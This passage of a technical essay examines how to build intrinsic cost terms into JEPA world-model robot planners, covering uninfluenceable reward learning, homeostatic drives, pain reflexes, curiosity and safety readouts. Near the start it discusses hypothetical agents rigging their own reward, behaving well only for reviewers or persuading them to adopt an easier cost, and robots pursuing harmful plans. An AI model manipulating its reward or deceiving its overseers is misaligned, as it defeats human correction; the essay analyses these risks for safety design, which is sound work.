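Preventing rigging is not quite enough. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded for losing. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process passes the test. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

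The safe case is an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. Armstrong and colleagues also give a method, based on counterfactuals, for converting any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. A cost can therefore be learned without drifting, but somebody has to specify which facts settle the reward, and the agent must not be able to alter that rule. The learned cost still contains a fixed, hand-written part, which specifies how to learn values rather than the values themselves.

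### Immutability as a matter of degree

Leventov thinks the contrast between fixed and learned costs is overdrawn. When Byrnes asked, in the comments on his 2023 post, how a fixed cost could read changing latent variables, Leventov answered that mutability is a spectrum. In his view, a module that designers call immutable still learns, but very slowly, as engineers revise it between versions of the AI. He thinks people should update the intrinsic cost "very slowly, with governance and caution", and also slow changes to the world model so that the cost, the critic and people's understanding of the AI can keep up. He suggests that the higher levels of the world model might have to stay much the same for five years or more to give people time to adjust to a new kind of mind.

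This sensibly describes how engineers would treat the module, and it fits LeCun's later plan to refine guardrails by trial and error. It fits his 2022 wording less well, because that wording rules out external modification as well as learning, though he may have meant only deployed agents.

Whether slow updating protects anyone depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A robot that plans ten minutes ahead gains nothing by influencing a yearly review. An agent that plans over several years might behave well for the reviewers, or persuade them to adopt a cost that is easier to satisfy, and Armstrong and colleagues' analysis would apply to it in full. Slow updating would also sacrifice much of the ongoing learning about the world that LeCun wants, since the agent's higher-level understanding would hardly change in five years.

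### The altruism controller

Leventov's altruism controller is a monitor, inside the critic or beside it, that would keep statistics on how much of a plan's cost comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power, resources and curiosity. The normal balance depends on the situation and the level of planning. When a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, saving energy and gathering information will usually dominate. Over a whole day, people's happiness should matter more than a full battery. On an uncrewed spacecraft, even the plan for a day would have little to do with people.

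The controller intervenes when the situation is completely new, or when instrumental terms drive a plan much more than usual. The agent then reconsiders at a higher level of planning, or the configurator adjusts the actor, which may make its proposals more prosocial.

This would catch some bad plans, such as the robot's plan to lock itself in the charging room. If social terms normally account for 70% of the cost of the robot's plans for a day (an invented figure), that plan would stand out because it rests entirely on the battery term. The plan to drug patients until they praise the machine would not stand out, because its appeal comes almost entirely from the social terms. The check for new situations might still flag it, but that only sends the plan back for reconsideration, where the same social terms would score it again.

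The controller can't replace the intrinsic cost, because it works by comparing terms that the intrinsic cost has to supply. It also needs someone to specify which terms count as social, what balance is normal in a hospital or a kitchen, and how large a departure should trigger a review. If the controller learns the normal balance from the robot's own past plans, a robot that gradually becomes more selfish may never trigger a review.

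Leventov also proposes adding components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan respects a discipline such as ethics, epistemology or game theory. He thinks this is difficult because people disagree about these disciplines. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if a single person were the only judge of what counts as good philosophy or physics.

### Plans copied from a language model

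Leventov answered three weeks later with a much longer follow-up, in which he drops the altruism controller as unprincipled and removes the cost module altogether. Values now come from a large language model at about the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6, neither of which existed yet. People give it a list of approved textbooks on ethics, rationality, physics and other subjects. For each imaginary situation, it drafts a plan, then criticises and revises the draft using one textbook after another until the plan stops changing.

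These written plans become training examples for the JEPA agent. The agent's own plans are sequences of latent states and actions, so Leventov proposes training one network to produce such a plan and another to explain it in words. Training adjusts both until the explanations resemble the language model's examples. The networks would be GFlowNets, which learn to generate good candidates more often than poor ones. The language model would also receive another document listing the robot's physical needs, such as its safe temperature range and power consumption.

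According to Leventov, one advantage of learning the cost or supplying it from outside is that the agent could sacrifice itself to save people. LeCun adds his cost terms together, so if the agent's destruction has an infinite cost, no benefit to anyone can outweigh it. A designer could fix this by making that cost large but finite.

The follow-up is more concrete than the controller, and its specification would go into the choice of textbooks and the language model's reading of them. Leventov acknowledges that repeated criticism may not make the plans follow the textbooks strictly, and that the language model's own alien habits of thought could carry over. Training the networks might also cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model. When a commenter asked why anyone who already had a well-behaved language-model planner would use it to train a JEPA agent, Leventov conceded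 that there wasn't much reason to, unless the greater speed turned out to matter.

### Expected free energy with a term missing

Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, holds that perception and action both serve to keep an agent's observations from surprising it. When planning, the agent minimises its expected free energy, which is low for plans that lead to preferred observations or teach the agent something. This single quantity covers both goals and curiosity, so active inference might seem to avoid the need for a list of drives.

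Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, prove that the cost in JEPA planners matches most of this quantity. The match is exact under idealised assumptions, chiefly that training spreads the latent states evenly in all directions in a bell-shaped cloud. For a plan with predicted states z_τ and a goal z_g, the expected free energy is, up to a constant, the sum over time steps of

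‖z_τ − z_g‖² / 2σ_g² − coverage − disagreement

The first part is the familiar distance to the goal, and σ_g sets how strict the goal is. Some planners already compute disagreement, which is the spread between the predictions of several world models. Coverage measures how varied a plan's future states would be, and Arnez and Gomez-Villa find that no current JEPA world model computes it.

Adding the coverage term would give these planners something like LeCun's curiosity drive, derived from a general principle instead of written by hand. It would not address battery level or the safety of people nearby. The sign of the disagreement term also matters. In the formula, disagreement lowers the total, so the agent seeks out situations where its models disagree. A planner that penalizes disagreement stays where its models agree, which is probably what most people would want from a robot in a kitchen.

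Arnez and Gomez-Villa point out that the distance between two latent states is the same in both directions, but many changes in the world go only one way. A robot can break a plate in one step and never restore it, even though the distance from "intact" to "broken" equals the distance back. If a planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses this distance to estimate how much work remains, the estimate is good only when actions are more or less reversible. This limit bears on safety because injuries are not reversible, while the actions in the planners' benchmarks mostly are.

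The theory does have a place for drives, which is the agent's preferences. Arnez and Gomez-Villa write these as a probability that is highest at the goal and falls off around it, in proportion to

exp(−‖z − z_g‖² / 2σ_g²)

The planning cost is minus the logarithm of this probability, which recovers the squared distance. A designer could multiply the preference by exp(−w × h(z)), where h(z) measures harm to people in state z. Taking minus the logarithm then adds w × h(z), one weighted term of LeCun's intrinsic cost, to the planning cost. The designer would still have to write h and choose w.

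## Terms a sensor can supply: pain, energy and curiosity

Writing h is fairly easy for the bodily terms on LeCun's list, because ordinary sensors measure most of the quantities involved. The delay view implies this, and Byrnes accepts it, although he worries about what a capable agent would do to keep its battery charged. If this is right, something other than difficulty must explain why these terms are missing.

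### Three terms for a robot arm

A robot arm on a battery-powered base might have a force sensor in its wrist, a thermometer in each motor and a charge gauge. Its designers could write three intrinsic-cost terms, each 0 in normal operation and rising to 1 where they expect damage or a shutdown.

| Term | Measured quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | F, contact force in newtons | max(0, F − 40) / 40 | 70 newtons costs 0.75 |
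| Heat | T, temperature of the hottest motor in °C | max(0, T − 70) / 20 | 88 °C costs 0.9 |
| Charge | q, charge as a fraction of full | max(0, 0.4 − q) / 0.4 | 10% charge costs 0.75 |

The limits are invented, and real ones would come from the manufacturer's data sheets. The battery term in the stuck-door example was 1 minus the charge, so it always gave the robot some reason to recharge. The battery term here is zero above a set point of 40%, so a robot at 80% gains nothing by going to the charger unless it expects to run low within its planning horizon.

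The robot needs predicted values of F, T and q to score a plan, and these are much easier to get for some terms than for others.

The change in a robot's charge is simple to calculate. If a robot with a 500 watt-hour battery draws 200 watts for six minutes, it uses 20 watt-hours, or 4% of a full charge.

Temperature requires a model of how the motor heats up and cools down. A simple one is

T_next = T + (R × I² − k × (T − T_room)) × Δt / c

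where I is the current through the motor, R its electrical resistance, k the rate at which it loses heat to the room, c the energy needed to warm it by one degree, and Δt the length of a time step. Take R = 0.5 ohms, k = 1 watt per degree and c = 500 joules per degree, with the motor at 70 °C in a room at 25 °C. At 10 amps it gains 50 watts and loses 45, so it hardly warms. At 20 amps it gains 200 watts and reaches about 88 °C within a minute. The planner can calculate this if it knows the current, but the current depends on the weight of whatever the arm lifts, which the planner may have to guess.

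Force is the hardest of the three to predict. It depends on whether the arm will touch something, where, and how much the object gives way. The world model has to learn this from recordings that include touch or force readings.

The planner also has to look far enough ahead. In the first two seconds at 20 amps, the motor warms by only 0.6 °C, which raises the cost by 0.03. Over a two-second horizon, a plan that will overheat the motor would therefore have almost the same cost as one that won't. The planner needs either longer plans or a critic trained to predict what tends to follow heavy lifting.

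### Energy and the return to a set point

Other kinds of agent already have energy terms. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) describes a robot with a "Survival" drive that becomes active when its battery departs from the desired level. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses the signal

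M = ξ₁(1 − b) + ξ₂τ

where b is the battery level and τ the elapsed mission time, both as fractions of their maximum, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are weights. The first part is the same battery term as in the stuck-door example.

The best-developed theory of such drives comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of regulated quantities, such as glucose and body temperature, each with an ideal value or set point. The drive measures how far the whole list is from its set points:

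D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the function. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, a robot whose battery is 4 units below its set point has a drive of √(4⁴) = 16. One unit of charge reduces the drive to √(3⁴) = 9, for a reward of 7. The same charge gives a reward of only 1 when the battery is 1 unit short. If the battery is 4 units short and a motor is also 5 units too hot, the drive starts at √(4⁴ + 5⁴) ≈ 29.7 and one unit of charge reduces it to √(3⁴ + 5⁴) ≈ 26.6, for a reward of 3.1 instead of 7.

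Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to match how animals behave. Food is worth more to a hungry animal, and one urgent need makes others less pressing. In a plain weighted sum with one term per quantity, as in LeCun's formula, one need does not change how pressing the others are. But a designer could use the whole drive as a single term in that sum.

LeCun's cost adds up how bad each state is, whereas this reward measures improvement. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the two lead to the same behaviour if the agent discounts the future. In discrete steps, with a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward is

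(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises its reward by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the drives between the first and last states cancel, leaving a total reward of D₀ − D_T. A plan that nearly burned out a motor would then score as well as a gentle one, provided the motor had cooled by the end. LeCun's cost avoids this because it scores every predicted state directly.

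The theory also covers cases where an agent misjudges an outcome. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to work for water they could drink but not for the same water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive. On this account, saccharin is attractive because it tastes as if it contained energy.

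A planner could make the same mistake. If it inferred charging from the green light on the dock, it might accept a dock that lit up but supplied no power. The proof holds only if the estimates are right on average, so reading the charge gauge is much safer than inferring the charge from a picture.

Most of this work trains agents by trial and error, though Keramati and Gutkin also sketch a version that predicts an outcome and calculates its reward in advance, as LeCun's planner would. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the framework, presents autonomous robots as a future application.

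### Pain as a reflex

In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) built a pain system for a real robot arm. They modelled a layer of artificial skin 2 centimetres thick, filled with simulated nerve cells. More cells fire as an object pushes deeper, and the signal also depends on speed, pressure and repeated contact.

Thresholds on the pressure signal divide contacts into four classes:

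| Class | Response |
|---|---|
| No pain | Carry on with the task and compensate for the disturbance |
| Light | Pull back smoothly, then return |
| Moderate | Pull back quickly and further, then return |
| Severe | Give up the task, hold up only the arm's own weight and wait for help |

For the physical tests, Kuehn and Haddadin put a commercial fingertip sensor on a KUKA arm and used its readings in place of the simulated nerve signals. A person pressed the fingertip with different amounts of force, and the arm responded according to the pain class. They also gave the arm a temperature reflex. When the sensor touched a cup of freshly boiled water, every joint moved back by 5 degrees and the arm waited 4 seconds, values they found by trial.

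The pain signal could serve as a cost term with little change, because it already converts pressure and heat into degrees of harm. But the controller has no world model and reacts only after contact. A planner could avoid the contact, but it would be too slow to replace the reflex. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action, and by then a hot cup would already have damaged the robot. A robot would probably need both a fast reflex outside the planner and a pain term inside it.

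In *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, Kuehn told Ackerman that pain protects people by making them move away from its source. He also argued that protecting a robot protects the people working beside it, because undetected damage can cause accidents. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) is a later study of withdrawal reflexes in an arm covered in artificial skin.

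### Wear that safe experience cannot reveal

An agent that learns from discomfort can often avoid serious harm without experiencing it first. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its set point never got more than 40 units from it in a million steps. It moved one unit at a time, was punished for each step away from the set point, and could always step back.

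Mechanical wear doesn't allow this, because a worn joint can't step back. Maass, in the September 2026 paper on floor layers and their knees, represents the condition of a body by a number M that falls with use:

M_next = M − d / κ

Here d is the wear caused by the work, and κ is the body's resistance to wear, which varies between bodies and is never observed by the agent. Suppose two robots have κ = 10 and κ = 20. After gentle work with a total d of 0.2, the first has lost 2% of its condition and the second 1%, a difference that a rough sensor could easily miss. After a total d of 2, the robots are easy to tell apart, but the first has already lost 20% of its condition and the second 10%. Maass proves that, in general, evidence about κ grows only in proportion to the wear already suffered.

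His agents therefore have a pain signal instead of an estimate of κ. The signal rises with the strain of the current activity and with existing wear. Each period, the agent chooses the most productive mix of activities whose remembered pain stays below a ceiling. It treats untried activities as painless, so pain first drives it to the most productive work it hasn't tried, which may be just as harmful.

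A lasting memory of pain stops an agent from returning to the work that caused it. Floor layers who remembered only the last period's pain returned to heavy work 6.6 times in a career and gained about one year over those who felt no pain. Those with a lasting memory never returned and gained 4.4 years.

Maass also simulated three kinds of machine:

| Machine | Measure | No pain signal | Signal, no lasting memory | Signal and memory |
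|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | Months in service | 52 | 323 | 289 |
| Rover | Months in service | 120 | 316 | 318 |
| Fleet of machines with hidden defects | Share written off | 55% | 53% | 15% |

The care robot does slightly worse with a lasting memory because it can calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, so a memory of past pain adds nothing. A planner with a good world model would also gain little from such a memory, since it could predict the strain of a plan before trying it. The rover's wear is predictable, and simply being careful from the first day would have gained 181 of the 196 extra months.

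Maass concludes that a pain signal helps only when damage is unpredictable for the individual machine, easy to avoid and serious if ignored. The signal also matters much less if designers have data on many bodies. For floor layers with policies trained on a whole population, it added only 0.65 years and slightly reduced output. Floor layers who knew from the start which work was gentlest lasted to 61.5, longer than those who had to learn this from pain.

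These simulations use simplified jobs and bodies, but the argument about wear doesn't depend on those details. It supports LeCun's decision to have designers write the bodily terms, because a robot that had to learn its own limits would damage itself in the process, while a manufacturer can learn them from machines that have already failed.

### Curiosity

A curiosity term needs no special sensor, because the agent can compute it from its own predictions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (November 2026) compares 24 built-in drives in the same learning agent. Each drive takes part of the world model's latent state as input and returns a reward. In the simplest drive, the reward is the error in predicting the next latent state. The drive affects the world model only by influencing what experience the agent collects.

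Curiosity requires no labels, so it is easier to connect to a latent state than charge or pain. It is less fixed than LeCun's wording suggests, though, because the reward formula can stay the same while the networks that supply its inputs keep learning.

In the survival game Craftax, the agents explored for 5 million steps and then played for points without any practice. The agent with the best drive reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own rewards. After 500,000 steps of practice at playing for points, the best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent without pretraining needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many.

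The successful drive, Never Give Up, multiplies two measures of a state's novelty, one relative to recent states and the other relative to all the states the agent has seen. More elaborate drives weren't generally better. Across nine settings, plain prediction error produced an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for a well-known refinement of it.

One of the three world models in the study predicts the next encoding, much as a JEPA does. It generally did worse than a model that reconstructs the image. The Craftax figures above come from the reconstructing model, so a JEPA may do worse than those figures.

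Plain prediction error can also trap an agent in front of something that will never become predictable, such as static on a screen. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) designed a drive to avoid this. They modelled an experiment in which a zebrafish's swimming no longer moves it through its surroundings. In this situation, a real fish struggles, gives up for a while and then tries again.

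The simulated fish has two models of the world. One learned in normal water, where swimming works, and is then frozen. The other keeps learning. If ε_t is the disagreement between their predictions at time t, and ε̂_t is a running average of it, the reward is

r_t = |ε̂_t − ε_t|

The simulated fish is rewarded when the disagreement changes, so it has a reason to alternate between swimming and resting. A small penalty on effort makes it explore resting. By 10 million steps, it was switching steadily between swimming and resting. With four other curiosity drives, it ended up either always active or always passive. The new drive also accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in recordings of neurons and the glial cells that support them in real fish.

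The frozen model is a kind of hardwired expectation, which fits LeCun's idea of an unchanging module. But Keller and colleagues use their world models only to generate rewards, not to plan. The drives in the 24-drive study also train a policy instead of scoring candidate plans, and so does the curiosity drive that *InDRiVE* (2025) applies to simulated driving.

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity term to a JEPA planner. Its example is a robot looking for a fridge that is out of view. A model that predicts a single future will predict that the fridge is wherever it stood in the training data. Their model samples several futures for the same actions, and the planner gives a bonus to plans for which the samples vary most. The robot therefore looks where the outcome is uncertain. The planner's success rate was up to 22% higher than LeWorldModel's.

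The bonus comes close to the coverage term that Arnez and Gomez-Villa had found missing from every JEPA world model a few months earlier. It is a hand-written curiosity term inside the planning cost, although it is a narrower drive than an infant's interest in dropping toys because it serves a goal that someone has set.

### What a JEPA planner would need

The main obstacle for the bodily terms is the planner's input. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the latent state consists of 327,680 numbers representing 256 image patches. None of them records the battery's charge, because camera images don't show it. Other prototypes add the arm's position. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey of earlier drive-based agents, notes that an agent's internal variables have to be part of its state. It also compares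 a robot's energy level to blood sugar, and its mechanical integrity to the bodily integrity that pain protects.

The planner can carry charge and temperature as two extra numbers beside the latent state, update them with the formulas above and add their costs to the total, so the encoder doesn't need retraining.

Force is harder because a JEPA's output can't be interpreted without a trained readout, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes. A force limit therefore needs both a readout and recordings from a touch sensor. The amount of data seems manageable, since *TacForeSight* (2026) describes a world model of touch trained on 2,700 recorded interactions. However, adding touch doesn't by itself change the cost function. *ContactWorld* (2026) cites a planner that predicts both touch and vision but can still score plans against a visual goal.

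Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeelWorld*, went a step further and put touch into the cost. Their planner predicts latent states on a real robot with touch sensors, and minimises the sum over all predicted steps of

distance to goal image + g × (w_τ × distance to goal touch + w_s × ŝ)

where g is 1 if the model predicts contact and 0 otherwise, ŝ is the predicted probability that the object is slipping, and w_τ and w_s are weights. A trained readout supplies ŝ. The slip term depends only on the predicted state, not on the goal, so it has exactly the form of one of LeCun's ICᵢ.

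The robot picked up crisps and fruit and plugged in USB connectors, succeeding in 81.7% of trials on average. That was 32.5 percentage points more than a version that used only vision. The gain comes from touch sensing, the touch goal and the slip penalty together, so the penalty's share is unclear. Ma and colleagues penalise slipping because it spoils the task, not because it harms the robot. But a penalty for excessive force would need the same parts: a sensor, a readout and a weight.

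The remaining explanation for the missing terms is that there has been little demand for them. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) observes that most AI systems have no lasting model of their own internal state, and the planners have little use for one in their tests. V-JEPA 2-AC took 18 actions to pick up and place a cup, or about five minutes at 16 seconds per action. A laboratory arm usually runs on mains power and has its own overload protection, and its owners can repair it. By Maass's conditions, a pain signal would be worth very little there, because ignoring wear for five minutes does little harm.

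Short planning horizons are a technical obstacle too, but their importance also depends on how the agent is used. They would matter much more for a robot that works alone for months.

The delay view is largely right about the bodily terms and curiosity, but researchers could have written most of these terms without waiting for a better world model. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) already proposes an objective that rewards curiosity and penalizes the use of energy, sensing, computation and memory, though it is a research agenda without experiments. This doesn't count against Byrnes, who never said that a battery check was hard to write. If companies start selling JEPA robots that run on batteries for months without supervision, and their planners still don't account for battery charge, lack of demand will no longer be a good explanation for the missing energy term.

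## Terms that must be read from a learned state

A planner can track battery charge as a separate number alongside the latent state, but it can't track a person that way. A laser scanner can detect that something is close to the arm, but not whether it is a person, and it measures only the present. Scoring a plan requires predicting who will be near the arm two seconds from now and what the gripper will be holding. In LeCun's design, that information has to come from a predicted latent state. His cost terms for fire, human pain and human company all depend on that state, so a fixed function has to compute them from numbers whose meaning comes from training.

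### Why a fixed function loses its meaning

Suppose an encoder describes every scene with two numbers that happen to measure how close the nearest person is (p) and how bright the room is (q), with zero as the average for both. The designers write a cost term that equals 1 whenever the first number is above 1. After retraining, the encoder represents the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so (p, q) becomes (q, −p).

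| Scene | Old code | Cost | New code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person very close, average light | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Person at average distance, very bright | (0, 2) | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |

The term now penalizes the light instead of the person, even though the new encoder keeps the same information and supports equally good predictions. The change would not affect a goal-image planner, because the two scenes are about 2.8 apart in both codes and the planner re-encodes the goal image each time.

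Real latent states are much harder to interpret. DINO-WM's has 75,264 numbers, and a person in the scene may affect thousands of them without any single one meaning "person". A designer who writes the cost function before training can't know how the encoder will represent a person. After training, the designer can find out only by showing the encoder scenes whose contents someone has labelled. If the encoder then keeps learning, as LeCun wants, its representation gradually changes and the cost function no longer matches it.

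### When a JEPA recovers the true state

In the example, the encoder kept both quantities and only rotated them. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this is the best an encoder can do in one class of worlds, and that LeJEPA training pushes the encoder toward that result. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive frames similar encodings while keeping the encodings as a whole in a bell-shaped distribution, spread equally in every direction. The theorem assumes that the world's hidden quantities, such as positions and angles, vary independently, follow bell curves and drift at random in the same way at all times. An encoder that meets both training goals perfectly then outputs the hidden quantities, up to a rotation or reflection.

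The proof depends on how predictable each output is from one frame to the next. Let ρ be the correlation between successive values of a hidden quantity. An output that copies the quantity also has correlation ρ, while the matching quadratic feature has only ρ² and the cubic one ρ³. A mixture has

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

where the weights add up to 1. With ρ = 0.9, a pure copy scores 0.9, and an output that is half copy and half quadratic scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855. Training rewards a higher correlation, so it favours undistorted copies. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among the worlds they consider, this guarantee holds only for bell curves.

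If the code is only a rotation, each hidden quantity is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, which would make cost terms much easier to design. For a latent state of 192 numbers, 192 varied scenes with exact labels would in principle be enough to find the weights.

The paper's planning theorem is less helpful because it applies only to costs that rotation does not change. For those costs, planning in the latent space gives the same plans as planning in the true state. Distance to an encoded goal qualifies, because a rotation turns the state and the goal together. A cost term for people does not, because it depends on a particular direction in the latent space. The theorem therefore supports the cost that JEPA planners already use, but an intrinsic cost still needs a labelled readout.

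The assumptions are also unlikely to hold for people and knives. Whether anyone is in the room is a yes-or-no variable, so it doesn't follow a bell curve, and knives are usually near hands, so the two don't vary independently. Klindt and colleagues tested a milder violation with a simulated two-jointed arm. They measured recovery by R², which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, R² reached 0.95. On recordings of the arm carrying out a task, with the frames in each training pair one apart, it was 0.71 for one joint and −0.03 for the other. With the frames eight apart, it rose to about 0.8 for both. How well a quantity can be read can therefore depend on a training choice unrelated to safety.

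In another test, the encoder had fewer outputs than the world had hidden quantities. It kept roughly as many quantities as it had outputs and lost the rest. What determines which quantities it keeps is an open question, and the answer matters if the encoder could lose the position of a bystander.

### What readouts recover from trained models

Researchers use probing to test whether positions and angles can be read from a learned state. They freeze the encoder, train a small readout on frames where these values are known, and test it on other recordings. In *Hamiltonian JEPA*, Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026) did this for their own model, H-JEPA, and for LeWorldModel. The table gives the correlation between the true values and a linear readout's estimates.

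| Task | Quantity | H-JEPA | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | Fingertip position | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | Joint angles | 0.588 | 0.573 |
| Push-T | Position of the pusher | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| | Position of the block | 0.926 | 0.982 |
| | Angle of the block | 0.822 | 0.898 |
| Moving a cube | Gripper position | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| | Cube position | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| | Joint speeds | 0.432 | 0.088 |
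| | Gripper rotation (yaw) | −0.124 | −0.161 |

Positions can be read from H-JEPA's latent state very well, joint angles only moderately well, and gripper rotation not at all. Some of the failure is an artefact, because Zoabi and colleagues used raw angles, which make 359 degrees and 1 degree numerically far apart although they are nearly the same direction. The low scores for speed are less surprising, because the latent state comes from a single frame.

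Even a high correlation can leave a large error. LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.968 for the pusher's position corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of that position's normal spread. If people's distances from a robot had a spread of 1 metre, a readout with the same correlation would typically be off by about 25 centimetres. With the fingertip's correlation of 0.999, it would be off by about 4 centimetres.

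The information that a plain JEPA loses is often present in its input images. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, also found that gripper rotation could barely be read from LeWorldModel's learned state, with a correlation of at most 0.11. When they added the robot's own measurements to the training targets, the correlation rose to 0.98, although the encoder still received only images.

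Good planning doesn't show that a model's state is readable. H-JEPA plans better than LeWorldModel on Push-T but represents the block less clearly. Zoabi and colleagues also split each predicted final state from the Push-T planner into a part explained by known physical quantities and a remainder. Ranking the candidate plans by the remainder alone gave almost the same order as the full cost, with a rank correlation of 0.997, compared with 0.66 for the physical part. The ranking therefore depended mostly on features that nobody has named, so benchmarks give researchers little reason to make the named ones readable.

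### Four ways to attach a fixed term

Designers can deal with a learned code in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the system has to stay fixed.

| Design | What is still hardwired | Whether the encoder can keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with a frozen readout | Both networks and the cost formula | No |
| World model that also predicts named quantities | The list of quantities and the cost formula | Yes, while labels keep coming |
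| Decoder to images or text, which a function then scores | The scoring function | Yes, if the decoder learns with it |
| Readout retrained under fixed rules | The labelled examples, the retraining procedure and the cost formula | Yes |

Freezing everything is the simplest choice and the closest to LeCun's wording. The parking system described earlier and the social classifier that Byrnes imagines both work this way. But the "immutable" module then contains a trained network, and freezing that network preserves its mistakes. The robot also can't improve its perception after delivery, which rules out much of the continual learning that LeCun wants.

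Yan and colleagues' model is an example of the second design. Small extra networks, called heads, estimate the joint angles and the gripper's opening and pose from each latent state. Another head estimates how far the joints have moved between two states. The heads' errors are added to the training loss with a weight of 0.1, so the encoder learns to keep this information. Yan and colleagues discard the heads after training because a goal-image planner does not need them. A planner with an intrinsic cost could keep them as readouts.

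This kind of training doesn't seem to hurt planning. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, also tied latent states to the robot's physical configuration and motion. This raised success on all four of their tasks compared with the same model without it, and the full model reached 98% on Push-T. However, the robot already records its joint angles, so labels for its own body take no extra work, whereas someone has to measure a person's distance or run an existing person detector over the video and accept its errors.

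With a decoder, the scoring function works on pictures or sentences, whose format stays the same when the encoder changes. The designers could freeze an ordinary person detector and apply it to the decoded picture of each predicted state. This would be slow, since V-JEPA 2-AC compares 8,000 candidates per action. More seriously, a decoder can't restore information the encoder dropped. If two different scenes have the same latent state, the decoder must produce the same picture for both, and that picture may look convincing.

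The last design keeps the examples fixed instead of the network. The designers store labelled images, and whenever the encoder changes, the system encodes them again, retrains the readout and tests it on held-out images. If the readout scores below a set pass mark, the robot keeps the old encoder. The method in *AnySafe* would suit this approach, because a picture still shows the same forbidden state when the encoder changes. A planner could encode the picture again like a goal image, although the threshold for how similar a state may be to it would need recalibrating. Retraining literally violates LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must not learn, but it arguably still serves the rule's purpose, as long as the agent can't alter the examples or the pass mark.

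### An obstacle missing from the planner's state

All four designs fail if the latent state doesn't represent the danger. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a function IC(s), so two scenes with the same s get the same score, however the function is written.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this can happen in a very simple setting. A JEPA planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder receives two camera frames and the ball's position and velocity. A safety filter checks each five-push action and brakes the ball if a collision looks likely.

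They then made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. In the planner's latent space, the two scenes of a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than collision scenes from different pairs. The block was in the images, but the encoder had dropped it, probably because it could do well at its training tasks, predicting the next state and working out how the ball had been pushed, without recording where the block was.

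Mootz and colleagues compared three places where safety labels can enter the system. They set each filter's threshold to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Where the labels enter | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the planner's latent state | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
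| A separate encoder for safety | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced the collision rate to about 7%.

All three filters approximately met the 2% target overall, but the first let through 15% of the collisions that the block caused (third column of percentages). Most collisions involve the walls, which never move, so a filter that uses only the ball's position can catch those. A home robot could similarly pass an overall safety test while missing the rare cases that involve a child.

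Adding labels to the world model's training helped much less here than it did for Yan and colleagues' gripper. One possible reason is that Mootz and colleagues' labels marked only whether an action was dangerous, while Yan and colleagues' labels gave exact positions and angles. Both results come from narrow tests, and the maze experiment used only one trained copy of each of the first two models.

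The separate encoder doesn't fit easily into LeCun's design. It needs a camera image, and a planner has no images of the future, so the encoder scores only the next action from the current view. To score a whole plan, it would need its own world model, trained to predict what matters for safety.

### Failure classifiers and points of no return

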